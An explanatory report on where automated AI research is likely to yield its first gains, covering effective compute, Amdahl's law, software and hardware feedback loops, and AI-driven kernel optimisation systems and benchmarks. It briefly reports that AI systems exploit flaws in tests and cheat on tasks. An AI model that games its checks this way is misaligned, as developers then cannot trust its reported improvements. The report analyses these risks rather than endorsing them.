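# Where the first gains from automated AI research are likely to land

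## The parts of AI development that research can improve

Automated AI research uses AI systems to do the work of improving AI, from writing code and preparing training data to designing and running experiments. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines the field to include data collection, new algorithms and training procedures, and the design and manufacture of better hardware. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) used a narrower definition, the daily tasks of AI researchers and engineers, which excluded chip design. Under the wider definition, a better training method and a better circuit are both products of AI research, so it makes sense to ask which of them automation will improve first.

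There is already some evidence on that question. Reuters reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026 (*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, 2026). METR, an outside evaluator, has also examined the effect on the company's pace in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

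### How a model is made

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, its parameters. Developers start by gathering web pages, books, computer code and, increasingly, text generated by other models. They remove duplicates and junk, then split the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Pretraining comes next. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software compares those probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast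 how strong a model will be after pretraining.

After pretraining, a model is good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions, so developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as a programming problem, and a grader scores each one, often by running the code against tests. The training software then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Kaplan lists solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful and honest assistant among the things models learn at this stage. Reinforcement learning needs its own kind of data, called environments, which are practice tasks with graders attached. At a workshop described by Toner and colleagues, an employee of a leading AI company said he was generating around a thousand environments with internal AI tools, far more than he could have built himself.

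All of this runs on AI chips, processors that perform huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. A large training run links many thousands of them. Each chip has memory, which holds parameters and intermediate results, and an interconnect (cables, switches and the circuits that drive them) carries data between chips. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication. A compiler translates the researchers' description of a model into a sequence of kernels and data transfers, deciding which operations to merge and where to keep intermediate results. A bad choice leaves the arithmetic circuits idle while data is in transit, which happens often. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a ten-year roadmap for AI and hardware, calls data movement the dominant bottleneck and says that moving data now takes more energy than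 computing with it.

### The accounting equation

One line of multiplication connects these parts to the quality of the finished model:

**effective compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time × algorithmic efficiency**

The first four factors give training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the chips actually perform. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) uses the same four to estimate training compute from reported training times, as does *Estimation*, the research organisation Epoch AI's guide to its database of AI models.

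Peak speed is the arithmetic rate on the chip's data sheet, in FLOP per second. No real workload reaches it. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a workload achieves. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs, with memory bottlenecks and network delays among the causes of the shortfall. *DES-LOC* (2025), a paper on training with less communication between chips, cites systems research that reached 50% even for models with a trillion parameters.

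*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the operations, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Better data also counts, since it lets a developer reach the same level with fewer operations. A developer can use the gain to train an equally capable model with less compute or a better model with the same compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress both ways. Cunningham and colleagues write that algorithmic progress cut the training compute needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a factor of roughly 2.5 a year.

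Effective compute is then training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, with efficiency set to 1 in some fixed starting year.

Now some round numbers. Take 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, and run them at 40% utilisation for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. So 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train a model with a trillion parameters on about 58 trillion tokens.

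If better kernels lift utilisation from 40% to 50%, the same chips perform 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same 100 days, a gain of 25%. If researchers instead find a training method three times as efficient, the chips still perform 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the model is as good as one that would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP with the old method. The new method triples effective compute without changing training compute, which is a problem for compute thresholds, the legal rules that apply above a stated number of operations.

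Each part of AI development acts mainly on one factor:

| Factor | What moves it | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Spending and manufacturing capacity | 1.69× |
| Time | The developer's schedule | 1.53× |
| Peak speed | Chip design, including layout, and manufacturing technology | 1.41× |
| Utilisation | Kernels, compilers, memory and interconnect | about 1.1× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Training algorithms and data | 1.5× to 10×, depending on the estimate |

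The first four growth rates come from Epoch AI's breakdown of the largest training runs since 2018. The utilisation figure is based on only 22 models. The range for algorithmic efficiency comes from studies that Cunningham and colleagues collected. The low end is for small-scale pretraining, and the high end covers the entire training process. A widely used estimate for pretraining is 3× a year.

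More chips and longer runs together multiplied training compute by about 2.6 a year, and a developer can get both with money and time. Faster chips and better utilisation together multiplied it by about another 1.6 a year. On most of the estimates, algorithmic efficiency grew faster than this 1.6, which suggests that research has had the most to contribute in improving algorithms. The slow growth of utilisation understates the work behind it, because chips get faster and clusters get larger every year, and engineers have to write new kernels and network software just to keep utilisation at 40%.

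### Where the equation needs care

A chip's peak speed and its utilisation aren't independent. If memory already limits a workload, a new chip with twice the peak speed but no faster memory won't finish the run any sooner. Utilisation halves, so the product of the two is unchanged. This is the argument for co-design, in which engineers choose chip, memory, network and software together.

Algorithmic efficiency also depends on scale, although the equation uses a single symbol for it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures efficiency improvements as compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach some result divided by the compute the new one needs. The paper compares the compute needed to train language models with the Transformer, the architecture behind today's large models, and with the older LSTM. The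 Transformer's gain was about 8 for an easy loss target and 29 for a harder one, which takes more compute to reach, so the Transformer was worth more to developers with more chips.

They also found that gains overlap. Improvements whose individual gains multiply to 21.7× gave only 7.9× when combined. An AI system that reports ten separate 10% improvements to a training method may therefore have improved it by much less than the product of those gains. The largest models in these scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the conclusions about frontier models are extrapolations.

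The last difficulty is that the equation describes pretraining better than inference, which means running a finished or partly trained model to produce text. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference because the model has to write out all those attempts, and AI agents that carry out research use a lot too. Producing text token by token usually strains memory and interconnect more than arithmetic. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while raw arithmetic capacity grew 2.6×. A gain in memory design could therefore matter more to automated researchers than its effect on a pretraining run would suggest.

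### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a process can save at most the time that part takes. Under Amdahl's law, if a part takes a share *p* of the total time and engineers make it *s* times faster, the whole process takes 1 − *p* + *p*/*s* of its original time. For example, doubling the speed of a kernel that takes 20% of a training step shortens the step to 1 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9 of its original length. Even an infinitely fast kernel would only shorten it to 0.8.

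The same arithmetic applies to research itself. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If coding had taken half of a researcher's time, an eightfold speed-up would make the whole job about 1.8 times as fast. (Kwa's own estimate, from economic models whose assumptions some METR colleagues dispute, is more than 2.)

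The eight researchers and engineers whom Owen interviewed in 2024 described work in six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. They expected AI to take over coding and debugging well before it could come up with hypotheses or interpret results. The parts they thought hardest to automate would slow down the rest of the work.

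Cunningham and colleagues apply this reasoning to algorithms. Suppose training requires two processes, the total compute is the sum of what each uses, and AI keeps improving only one of them. Overall efficiency climbs quickly at first. Once the improved process needs almost no compute, the other uses nearly all of it, and progress stalls until someone improves that one too. They call this a "growth spurt". A spurt can also end when a part reaches a natural ceiling. For example, kernel efficiency that starts at 50% can at most double. In the worked example above, where utilisation starts at 40%, perfect kernels, compilers and networks could together deliver a 2.5× gain, and no more unless the chips got faster.

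### Three meanings of "first"

The "first gains" from automated AI research may mean the earliest gains, the largest, or the earliest to speed up further research, and these can occur in different areas.

The earliest gain is the first improvement, however small, that AI finds and developers use. The size of a gain is the factor by which it raises effective compute. A part of AI development can improve early and still yield only small gains because of the ceilings just described.

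Speeding up further research depends on the feedback delay, the time between finding an improvement and having it accelerate the next round of AI research. This delay can be short for algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers can use a better training algorithm in their next pretraining run, and that more efficient inference immediately cuts the cost of running models. Hardware is slower. Chen and colleagues put the pace of change in AI at months and in hardware at years. Even if an AI system found an excellent chip layout tomorrow, it would not make research agents run any faster until the chips were made and installed.

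The effect of a gain also depends on which computations it improves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while experiments took the other 90%. A kernel that saves a few percent on nearly every job speeds up the experiments as well as the final run. A training method that helps only at the largest scale improves the final model but does little for the experiments that come before it. Some gains may hardly speed up further AI research at all. For example, better medical training data could make a model far more useful to hospitals without improving its ability to do AI research.

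## What decides where automated research pays off first

Automated research is mostly trial and error. An AI system proposes a change, tests it, keeps it if the test goes well, then tries another. How fast this improves a given part of AI development depends on how long a trial takes and what it costs, whether a computer can check the result, and whether a good test score means a real improvement. It also depends on how much room for improvement is left and how soon developers can use what the system finds.

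Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as speeding up inference or getting better answers out of an existing model, and less with work that is harder to check, such as designing architectures. A computer can confirm in seconds that a new kernel runs faster than the old one and gives the same output, within rounding error. A new architecture is an improvement only if large models built on it are better, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm helped. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes a similar prediction for science in general, suggesting that formal fields may speed up first because software such as Lean can check proofs automatically.

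The more versions a system tries, the stricter its test has to be. Suppose it tries 100,000 versions of a kernel and ten are faster, but a flaw in the test lets through one bad version in a thousand. The system reports about 100 false improvements alongside the ten real ones. An engineer who tries 100 versions by hand probably wouldn't run into the flaw. AI systems also exploit flaws like this. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists cheating on tasks among the weaknesses of current systems.

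### A formula for the rate of gain

Most of these properties fit into one rough formula:

**rate of gain = trials per month × chance of success × size of each gain × share of total cost affected**

Here are two examples, a kernel and a new chip, with and without automation. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Trials per month | Chance of success | Size of gain | Share of cost | Rate of gain per month |
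|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, human engineer | 100 | 1 in 100 | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Kernel, automated search | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| New chip, human designers | 1/24 | 5 in 10 | 50% | 100% | 1% |
| New chip, AI designers | 1/24 | 9 in 10 | 50% | 100% | 1.9% |

A single chip that takes 26 seconds to compile, check and time a kernel can test about 100,000 versions in a month. In the example, each automated trial is a hundred times less likely to succeed than an engineer's, because the AI system tries many poor ideas that an engineer would skip, but the system still finds ten times as many improvements as the engineer.

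A new chip takes two years to design, manufacture and test. Better designers raise the odds that it turns out well, but they can't make the factory work faster, so automation doesn't quite double the rate of progress. Engineers can run more trials by testing designs in a simulator, but the simulator's score then has to predict how the finished chip will behave.

The last two rows may look surprisingly good because a 50% gain on everything a company computes is worth a lot. Averaged over two years, that gain nearly matches the one from the automated kernel search. But the chip takes 24 months to produce any gain, while the kernel search produces its first within days.

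Kernels won't keep improving at this rate, though. Thirty-five gains of 2% double a kernel's speed, so at ten gains a month, a kernel that started at half the hardware's limit would reach it in three and a half months. The search would slow well before then as the easy improvements ran out.

### Three feedback loops

A gain can also speed up the search for the next one, which the formula doesn't count. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought, traces AI progress to better software, better chips and more spending on chips. Each becomes a feedback loop once AI contributes to it.

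In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, data or code, which allows more research to be done on the same chips. If the improvement needs a new training run, the run can take three months or more. In the chip technology loop, AI helps design better chips. In the chip production loop, AI increases the number of chips, for example by earning the money to buy them or by helping to build and run factories. Chan and colleagues estimate that hardware delays last years, because hardware depends on manufacturing and construction.

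So software comes first on timing alone. Whether the software loop can keep itself going is a separate question, which Forethought illustrates with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. The one after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers need four and a half months to write, so progress slows even though there are more researchers. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes less time than the one before.

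The value *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Forethought's best guess was between 1 and 4, which it cut to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed supply of chips. For hardware, Forethought estimates that the cost of computing on graphics chips halved about five times for each doubling of research spending between 2006 and 2022, though it warns that this figure may be too high. Returns to research effort therefore look lower for software than for hardware, so the case for software coming first rests on its short delays.

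Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a self-sustaining research loop needs two things to grow quickly enough: the range of research tasks AI can do (capability) and the amount of research each chip can do (inference efficiency). Without enough capability growth, the tasks that still need humans hold up the rest, and without enough efficiency growth, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. On a scale where each needs to exceed 1, Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of simulated cases, but Tadepalli says this figure is not a probability because the data are so poor. A more reliable result is that efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of cases, so more efficient inference may do more to sustain the loop than further new abilities.

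Cunningham and colleagues reached a more negative result for the recent past. In their model, acceleration is self-sustaining only if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since early 2025, even if they accept a reported fourfold productivity gain at Anthropic, which they consider exaggerated. They also think the figure has been rising.

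### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

The main objection to a fast software loop is that AI research needs computing power as well as ideas. A million AI researchers running experiments on the same limited supply of chips may not achieve much more than a thousand would.

Economists would ask whether thinking and computation are substitutes or complements. With substitutes, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. With complements, extra amounts of one are worth little unless the other grows too. A standard way to write this down is the CES production function (the letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution):

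**F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ**

F is effective research effort, K is the computation available for experiments, L is the amount of thinking done by humans or AI, and γ sets the relative weight of K and L. The elasticity σ measures how easily K and L can replace each other. They are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The formula is undefined when σ equals 1, so economists use K^γ × L^(1 − γ) instead.

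The value of σ makes a large difference. If computation and thinking have equal weight, and thinking rises from 1 to 100 while computation stays at 1, research effort rises about 30-fold with σ = 2 and tenfold with σ = 1. With σ = 0.5, it less than doubles, and it stays below 2 however much thinking is added.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computation gets cheaper relative to salaries, companies should buy more of it per employee, and σ can be inferred from the strength of that response. Their first estimate was 2.58, which implies that computation and thinking are strong substitutes.

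Researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best current models, and those get more expensive as the models grow. Whitfill and Wu then used the number of these experiments, instead of raw computation, as an input, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is worth nothing without more large experiments.

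Both results come from the same spending pattern, in which salaries made up a shrinking share of the total. Raw computation got much cheaper over the same period, which fits companies replacing an expensive input with a cheap one. But the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than salaries. If companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments even as those experiments became more expensive, they must have had no good alternative.

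Neither estimate deserves much confidence, in part because they rest on only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research computation, so they took a press report that OpenAI's research spending on compute was a third of its training spending in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates are unaffected. If it changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong, as they acknowledge, because they have in effect assumed that the number of possible frontier experiments never changed. The first estimate fell to 0.89, just on the complements side, when they calculated the price of computation differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

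Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that complements are the safer assumption because they are common elsewhere in the economy. It cites an estimate of σ = 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, though manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research. At that value, research effort in the example above could never rise more than about fivefold.

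The disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be before its result can be trusted. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. It adds that better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more of them. But that helps only with experiments of a fixed size. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, a better algorithm improves the frontier model by the same factor as the experiments, so a company can run no more frontier-scale experiments than before. The scale effects that Gundlach and colleagues measured are another reason for caution, since a small test would have understated the Transformer's benefit.

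AI researchers could also choose their experiments better. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how efficiently AI systems use computation when they decide which experiments to run. In its most thorough set-up, which has the model think for longer, Opus 5.0 was 1.38 times as efficient as at its normal maximum effort. The uncertainty range is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain, and total cost rose by 53%. The extra cost might be worth it to a company whose experiments are waiting for chips, but would not be to one with chips to spare.

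A shortage of computation would also affect some parts of AI development much more than others. Testing a kernel takes one chip a few seconds, and testing a prompt takes a modest amount of inference. Even if σ is close to zero for architectures, automated researchers could keep improving kernels and prompts with a tiny share of a company's chips.

### What AI researchers expected in 2024

In two sets of interviews from 2024, people in the field said what they thought automation would speed up. AI systems have changed a great deal since then. According to Chan and colleagues, the best ones can now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks that take a few seconds in 2023.

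Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to consider an imaginary company in March 2024. The company replaces each employee with 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast, while its computing power for experiments keeps growing at the usual rate. They guessed that this 900-fold increase in thinking would make progress only 2 to 20 times as fast. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint.

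They expected small experiments to gain more than large ones. A small experiment mainly requires time to write the code, which AI can cut. A large experiment mainly requires computation, and engineers have usually removed the bugs at small scale before they start it, so perfect code would save little of that computation.

Interviewees disagreed about how often a small experiment can stand in for a large one. One expected that running experiments at smaller scale wherever possible would give a 5% speed-up, and another expected a tenfold speed-up. Some methods work only in large models. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2. Another thought computation would hardly matter for fine-tuning (short additional training of a finished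 model) or scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps).

Forethought found this very small sample of five people through its own contacts. It thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

Owen's interviewees rated monitoring training runs, coding and debugging as easier to automate. It's easy to tell whether a bug has been fixed, so even an unreliable AI system can help with debugging. The interviewees were unsure about performance engineering, which means making working code run faster or use less memory. One described having to reverse-engineer a chip's design to write faster code for it, and doubted that models' training data covered that sort of knowledge. Kernels have almost all the properties that suit automated search, so the interviewee was doubting whether AI systems knew enough to propose good changes. Running many trials makes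 up for some of that ignorance, since a system that can test 100,000 versions doesn't need every guess to be good.

Three of Owen's interviewees thought computation could hold automation back in another way. If automated researchers need a lot of computation to run, a company might prefer to use its chips for experiments and larger models.

### Where companies direct the effort

A part of AI development can be well suited to automation and still improve slowly if companies put their effort elsewhere, and Epoch AI argues that they have good commercial reasons to do so. By its estimate, research and development accounts for only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, and much of the benefit goes to people other than those who pay for it. It therefore expects AI companies to make more money from systems that do ordinary office work, such as operating commercial software,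 than from systems that do research.

So far, companies have done both. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. According to Chan and colleagues, companies have reason to automate their own research early because it would give them an edge over competitors and because they know their own work best. The two aims also overlap. A coding agent built for customers can also write kernels and training code for the company's own researchers, whereas improvements in chip design need more specialised tools and a manufacturer's cooperation.

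## Kernels: programs that make chips run faster

Kernels are quick to test and easy to check. They are also worth improving because a training run repeats the same ones for months, so even a small speed-up saves a lot of chip time.

### The roofline model

To run a kernel, a chip has to fetch numbers from memory and do arithmetic on them. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the shortest possible running time. Engineers call this the roofline model:

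**shortest possible time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak arithmetic speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)**

Memory bandwidth is how fast data can travel between the chip and its memory. For NVIDIA's B200, a recent data-centre chip, it is 8 trillion bytes per second. At the round figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second from the earlier worked example, the chip can do 125 operations for each byte it moves. A kernel that does fewer than 125 operations per byte is memory-bound, meaning that the arithmetic circuits spend part of their time waiting for data, while one that does more is compute-bound.

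Adding two long lists of numbers is an extreme memory-bound case. If each number takes two bytes, the chip moves six bytes for every addition (two numbers in, one out), and its arithmetic circuits run at about 0.1% of their peak. Multiplying large matrices does far more arithmetic per byte, because the chip can use each number many times after loading it. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a matrix multiplication followed by an addition, taken from a small language model. It moves about 126 million bytes and does 427 operations per byte. On a B200, the data transfer needs about 0.016 milliseconds and the arithmetic needs 0.06, so no kernel can finish in less than 0.06 milliseconds.

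Engineers mostly get closer to the limit with fusion, tiling and lower precision. Fusion merges several operations into one kernel, so intermediate results stay on the chip instead of going out to memory and back. Tiling cuts large matrices into blocks that fit in the chip's small, fast internal memory, so the chip loads each number fewer times. Lower precision stores each number in fewer bits, which reduces the data to move and usually speeds up the arithmetic, but loses some accuracy.

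Each of these ideas is fairly simple, but the choices interact. The best block size depends on the shape of the matrices, the precision, the chip and whatever else the kernel does, so there are far more combinations than an engineer could try by hand.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a coding agent of the same name that has since become the standard example of this kind of search. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the accompanying white paper, describe how it works:

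1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change and writes an evaluation function that scores any version of it. For a kernel, the score is speed, and a wrong answer disqualifies the version.
2. The system picks one program from a database of earlier attempts to serve as the parent. It puts the parent into a prompt, along with a few other programs and their scores.
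3. A language model proposes changes, each consisting of a piece of code to find and a piece to put in its place.
4. The system applies the changes, then compiles, runs and scores the new program. The tests start small and get harder, so broken versions drop out cheaply.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score, and the loop starts again.

AlphaEvolve got most of its proposals from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, and a smaller number of better ones from the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro. It needed only thousands of proposals, whereas FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, needed millions. AlphaEvolve can therefore use around 100 hours of computation to test each proposal. Testing a kernel takes far less than that, but other kinds of AI research need that much.

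AlphaEvolve maintains several separate populations and keeps good programs of different kinds. If it always chose its fastest program as the parent, it would soon be making tiny edits to one design. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applied the system to programs that compute on encrypted data, gives code length and complexity as examples of ways to distinguish these kinds. In that version, only correct, high-scoring programs went back into the database.

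### What it gained at Google

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up an important matrix multiplication in Gemini, its family of language models. The task was to choose how to divide the matrices into blocks, which is called tiling. Google's experts had already written rules for this, but AlphaEvolve found better ones. They made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

Amdahl's law explains the gap between those two numbers. If a kernel takes a share *p* of training time and becomes 1.23 times as fast, the run gets shorter by *p* × (1 − 1/1.23), or about 0.187*p*. Setting this equal to 1% gives:

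*p* = 0.01 / 0.187 ≈ 0.053

So the kernel must have taken about 5% of training time, though the 1% is presumably rounded and the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have shortened training by only that share.

A 1% saving is still worth having. In a 100-day run on 100,000 chips, it frees every chip for a day, or 2.4 million chip-hours in total. But it is tiny compared with the yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency, and a developer can't repeat it many times on the same kernel.

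AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for attention, the operation with which a Transformer relates each token to the others. In the best case, it achieved a 32.5% speed-up over low-level code that a compiler had already optimised and that engineers rarely edit by hand. Google DeepMind gave no figure for a whole model. If attention took a fifth of a model's running time, a 32.5% speed-up would reduce that running time by about 5%.

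The engineering time saved may matter more than either result. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, which makes it practical to tune kernels that engineers would otherwise not have had time for. AlphaEvolve also runs on Gemini and helped to train Gemini faster, which creates a feedback loop, but a 1% gain is too small to accelerate much.

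A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of Google's infrastructure, where it has also improved data-centre scheduling, compilers and a chip circuit. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's kernels but reports bigger gains for customers. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, trained and ran its models of molecular forces about four times as fast. Some of these gains may have come from changes outside the kernels. It's unclear how well tuned the customers' code was to begin with, but it probably had more room for improvement than code that Google's own specialists had worked on for years.

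### Faster than what?

Almost any speed-up can look impressive against a slow enough baseline. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark from 2025, has 250 main problems: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 whole models. The AI system receives a program written in PyTorch, the software library that most AI researchers use, and must write faster kernels for it. The usual baseline is PyTorch's "eager" mode, which runs operations one at a time and writes each result to memory before starting the next.

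That is an easy baseline to beat. *SOLAR* (2026), which presents a tool for calculating the roofline limit of PyTorch programs, finds that perfect kernels would run KernelBench's single operations 4.3 times as fast as eager mode and its whole models 54.6 times as fast. A system could therefore speed up a whole model tenfold and still leave it running at less than a fifth of the speed the hardware allows. Small models now do well on the easier problems. In *KernelZero*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that solved 75.8% of the single-operation problems on its first attempt and all of them within ten.

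PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, is a tougher baseline because it fuses operations automatically. *KernelOPT* (Poddar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to rewrite the kernels that this compiler generates, but left NVIDIA's own library kernels alone. The average speed-up was 1.40 times for single operations, 1.15 for short sequences of them and 1.07 for whole models. Amdahl's law would predict this pattern if larger programs spent more of their running time on parts that the agents hadn't improved.

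NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench, released in March 2026, scores kernels by how close they get to the hardware limit. (SOL stands for "speed of light", engineers' slang for that limit.) Lin and colleagues took 235 problems from 124 AI models, including language, image and speech models. The problems cover single operations, fused blocks, low-precision arithmetic and operations used to run finished models. The score is:

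**S = (T_b − T_SOL) / [(T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL)]**

T_k is the kernel's running time, T_b is the baseline's and T_SOL is the roofline limit. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50, a kernel that takes 75 scores 50 / (25 + 50), or about 0.67.

The baseline here is much stronger than eager PyTorch. NVIDIA had AI agents optimise each problem over several rounds, using only PyTorch and standard Python packages, and kept the fastest correct version. Across all the test cases, Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speed-up over the original PyTorch code and how far it remained from the hardware limit. A score based on that limit is therefore more informative than a plain speed-up.

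### Progress during 2026

Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reported a mean score of 0.754 across all 235 problems in June, up from a previous best of 0.699. This closed 18% of the gap to a perfect score. The company, which builds automated research systems, used the same system to set records in training small language models.

By 11 November an Amazon system was in first place on the three leaderboards it had publicly entered. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores that average about 0.835 over the 209 problems on those boards. Recursive's average of 0.754 is only roughly comparable, because it includes 26 more problems and NVIDIA reserves the right to update its baselines. Amazon's lead was fragile, as other teams overtook it on two of the boards in early November and it regained first place by publishing more of its kernels.

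CompoundingKernel uses a loop similar to AlphaEvolve's but leaves more of the decisions to a language model. For each problem, a controller reads an archive of every correct kernel so far, chooses one to build on or asks for a new design, and writes a direction for each available agent. Each agent edits, compiles and times a kernel, and software outside the model checks the result. More than a thousand agents ran at once, all using Claude Opus 5.5. They started from the PyTorch definition of each problem, with no example kernels, and never saw an official score.

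On NVIDIA's machines, the resulting kernels were on average 4.40 times as fast as the benchmark's optimised baseline. On Amazon's machines, nearly the same set was 11.2 times as fast as torch.compile. Most of this two-and-a-half-fold difference comes from the baseline, since torch.compile was about 2.1 times slower than NVIDIA's optimised code. The rest comes from the higher clock speed of Amazon's chips.

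The speedup also varied widely from problem to problem. The kernels were at least ten times as fast as the baseline on 39 problems, but less than 1.5 times as fast on 21, including two where they were slower. Kernels for plain matrix multiplications and full model layers were among the furthest from the hardware limit. This matters because matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in a large language model. Qu and colleagues plan to test their kernels in software that serves real models, and they expect a smaller gain there because such software already uses well-tuned library kernels.

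### Why more agents didn't mean more progress

Early in Amazon's run, agents had reserved every chip and about five requests were waiting for each, yet the chips were busy only about 13% of the time. An agent reserved a chip for the whole job, including 12 to 15 seconds of start-up and the compilation, which didn't need a chip. The team moved compilation out of the reserved period, cut the start-up time to milliseconds and made a few other changes. The number of kernels tested per hour rose 3.6-fold with the same chips and the same number of agents.

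Qu and colleagues conclude that the rate of reliable measurements limits how far this kind of search can scale. They didn't test this directly by varying the number of agents, but their comparison of the language-model controller with a conventional search program on 38 problems supports it. The controller did better on 35 problems when both had equal time, but on only 15 when both made an equal number of attempts. It won the equal-time comparison by making 2.4 times as many correct attempts, and its choices of what to try next were about as good as the conventional program's.

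This clarifies what "trials per month" should mean when estimating the rate of gain. Adding more automated engineers does little once the test machines are full, so even the experiments that need the least compute can run short of hardware. The shortage is easier to fix than it would be for large training experiments, though, and Amazon got most of its improvement by reorganising the queue.

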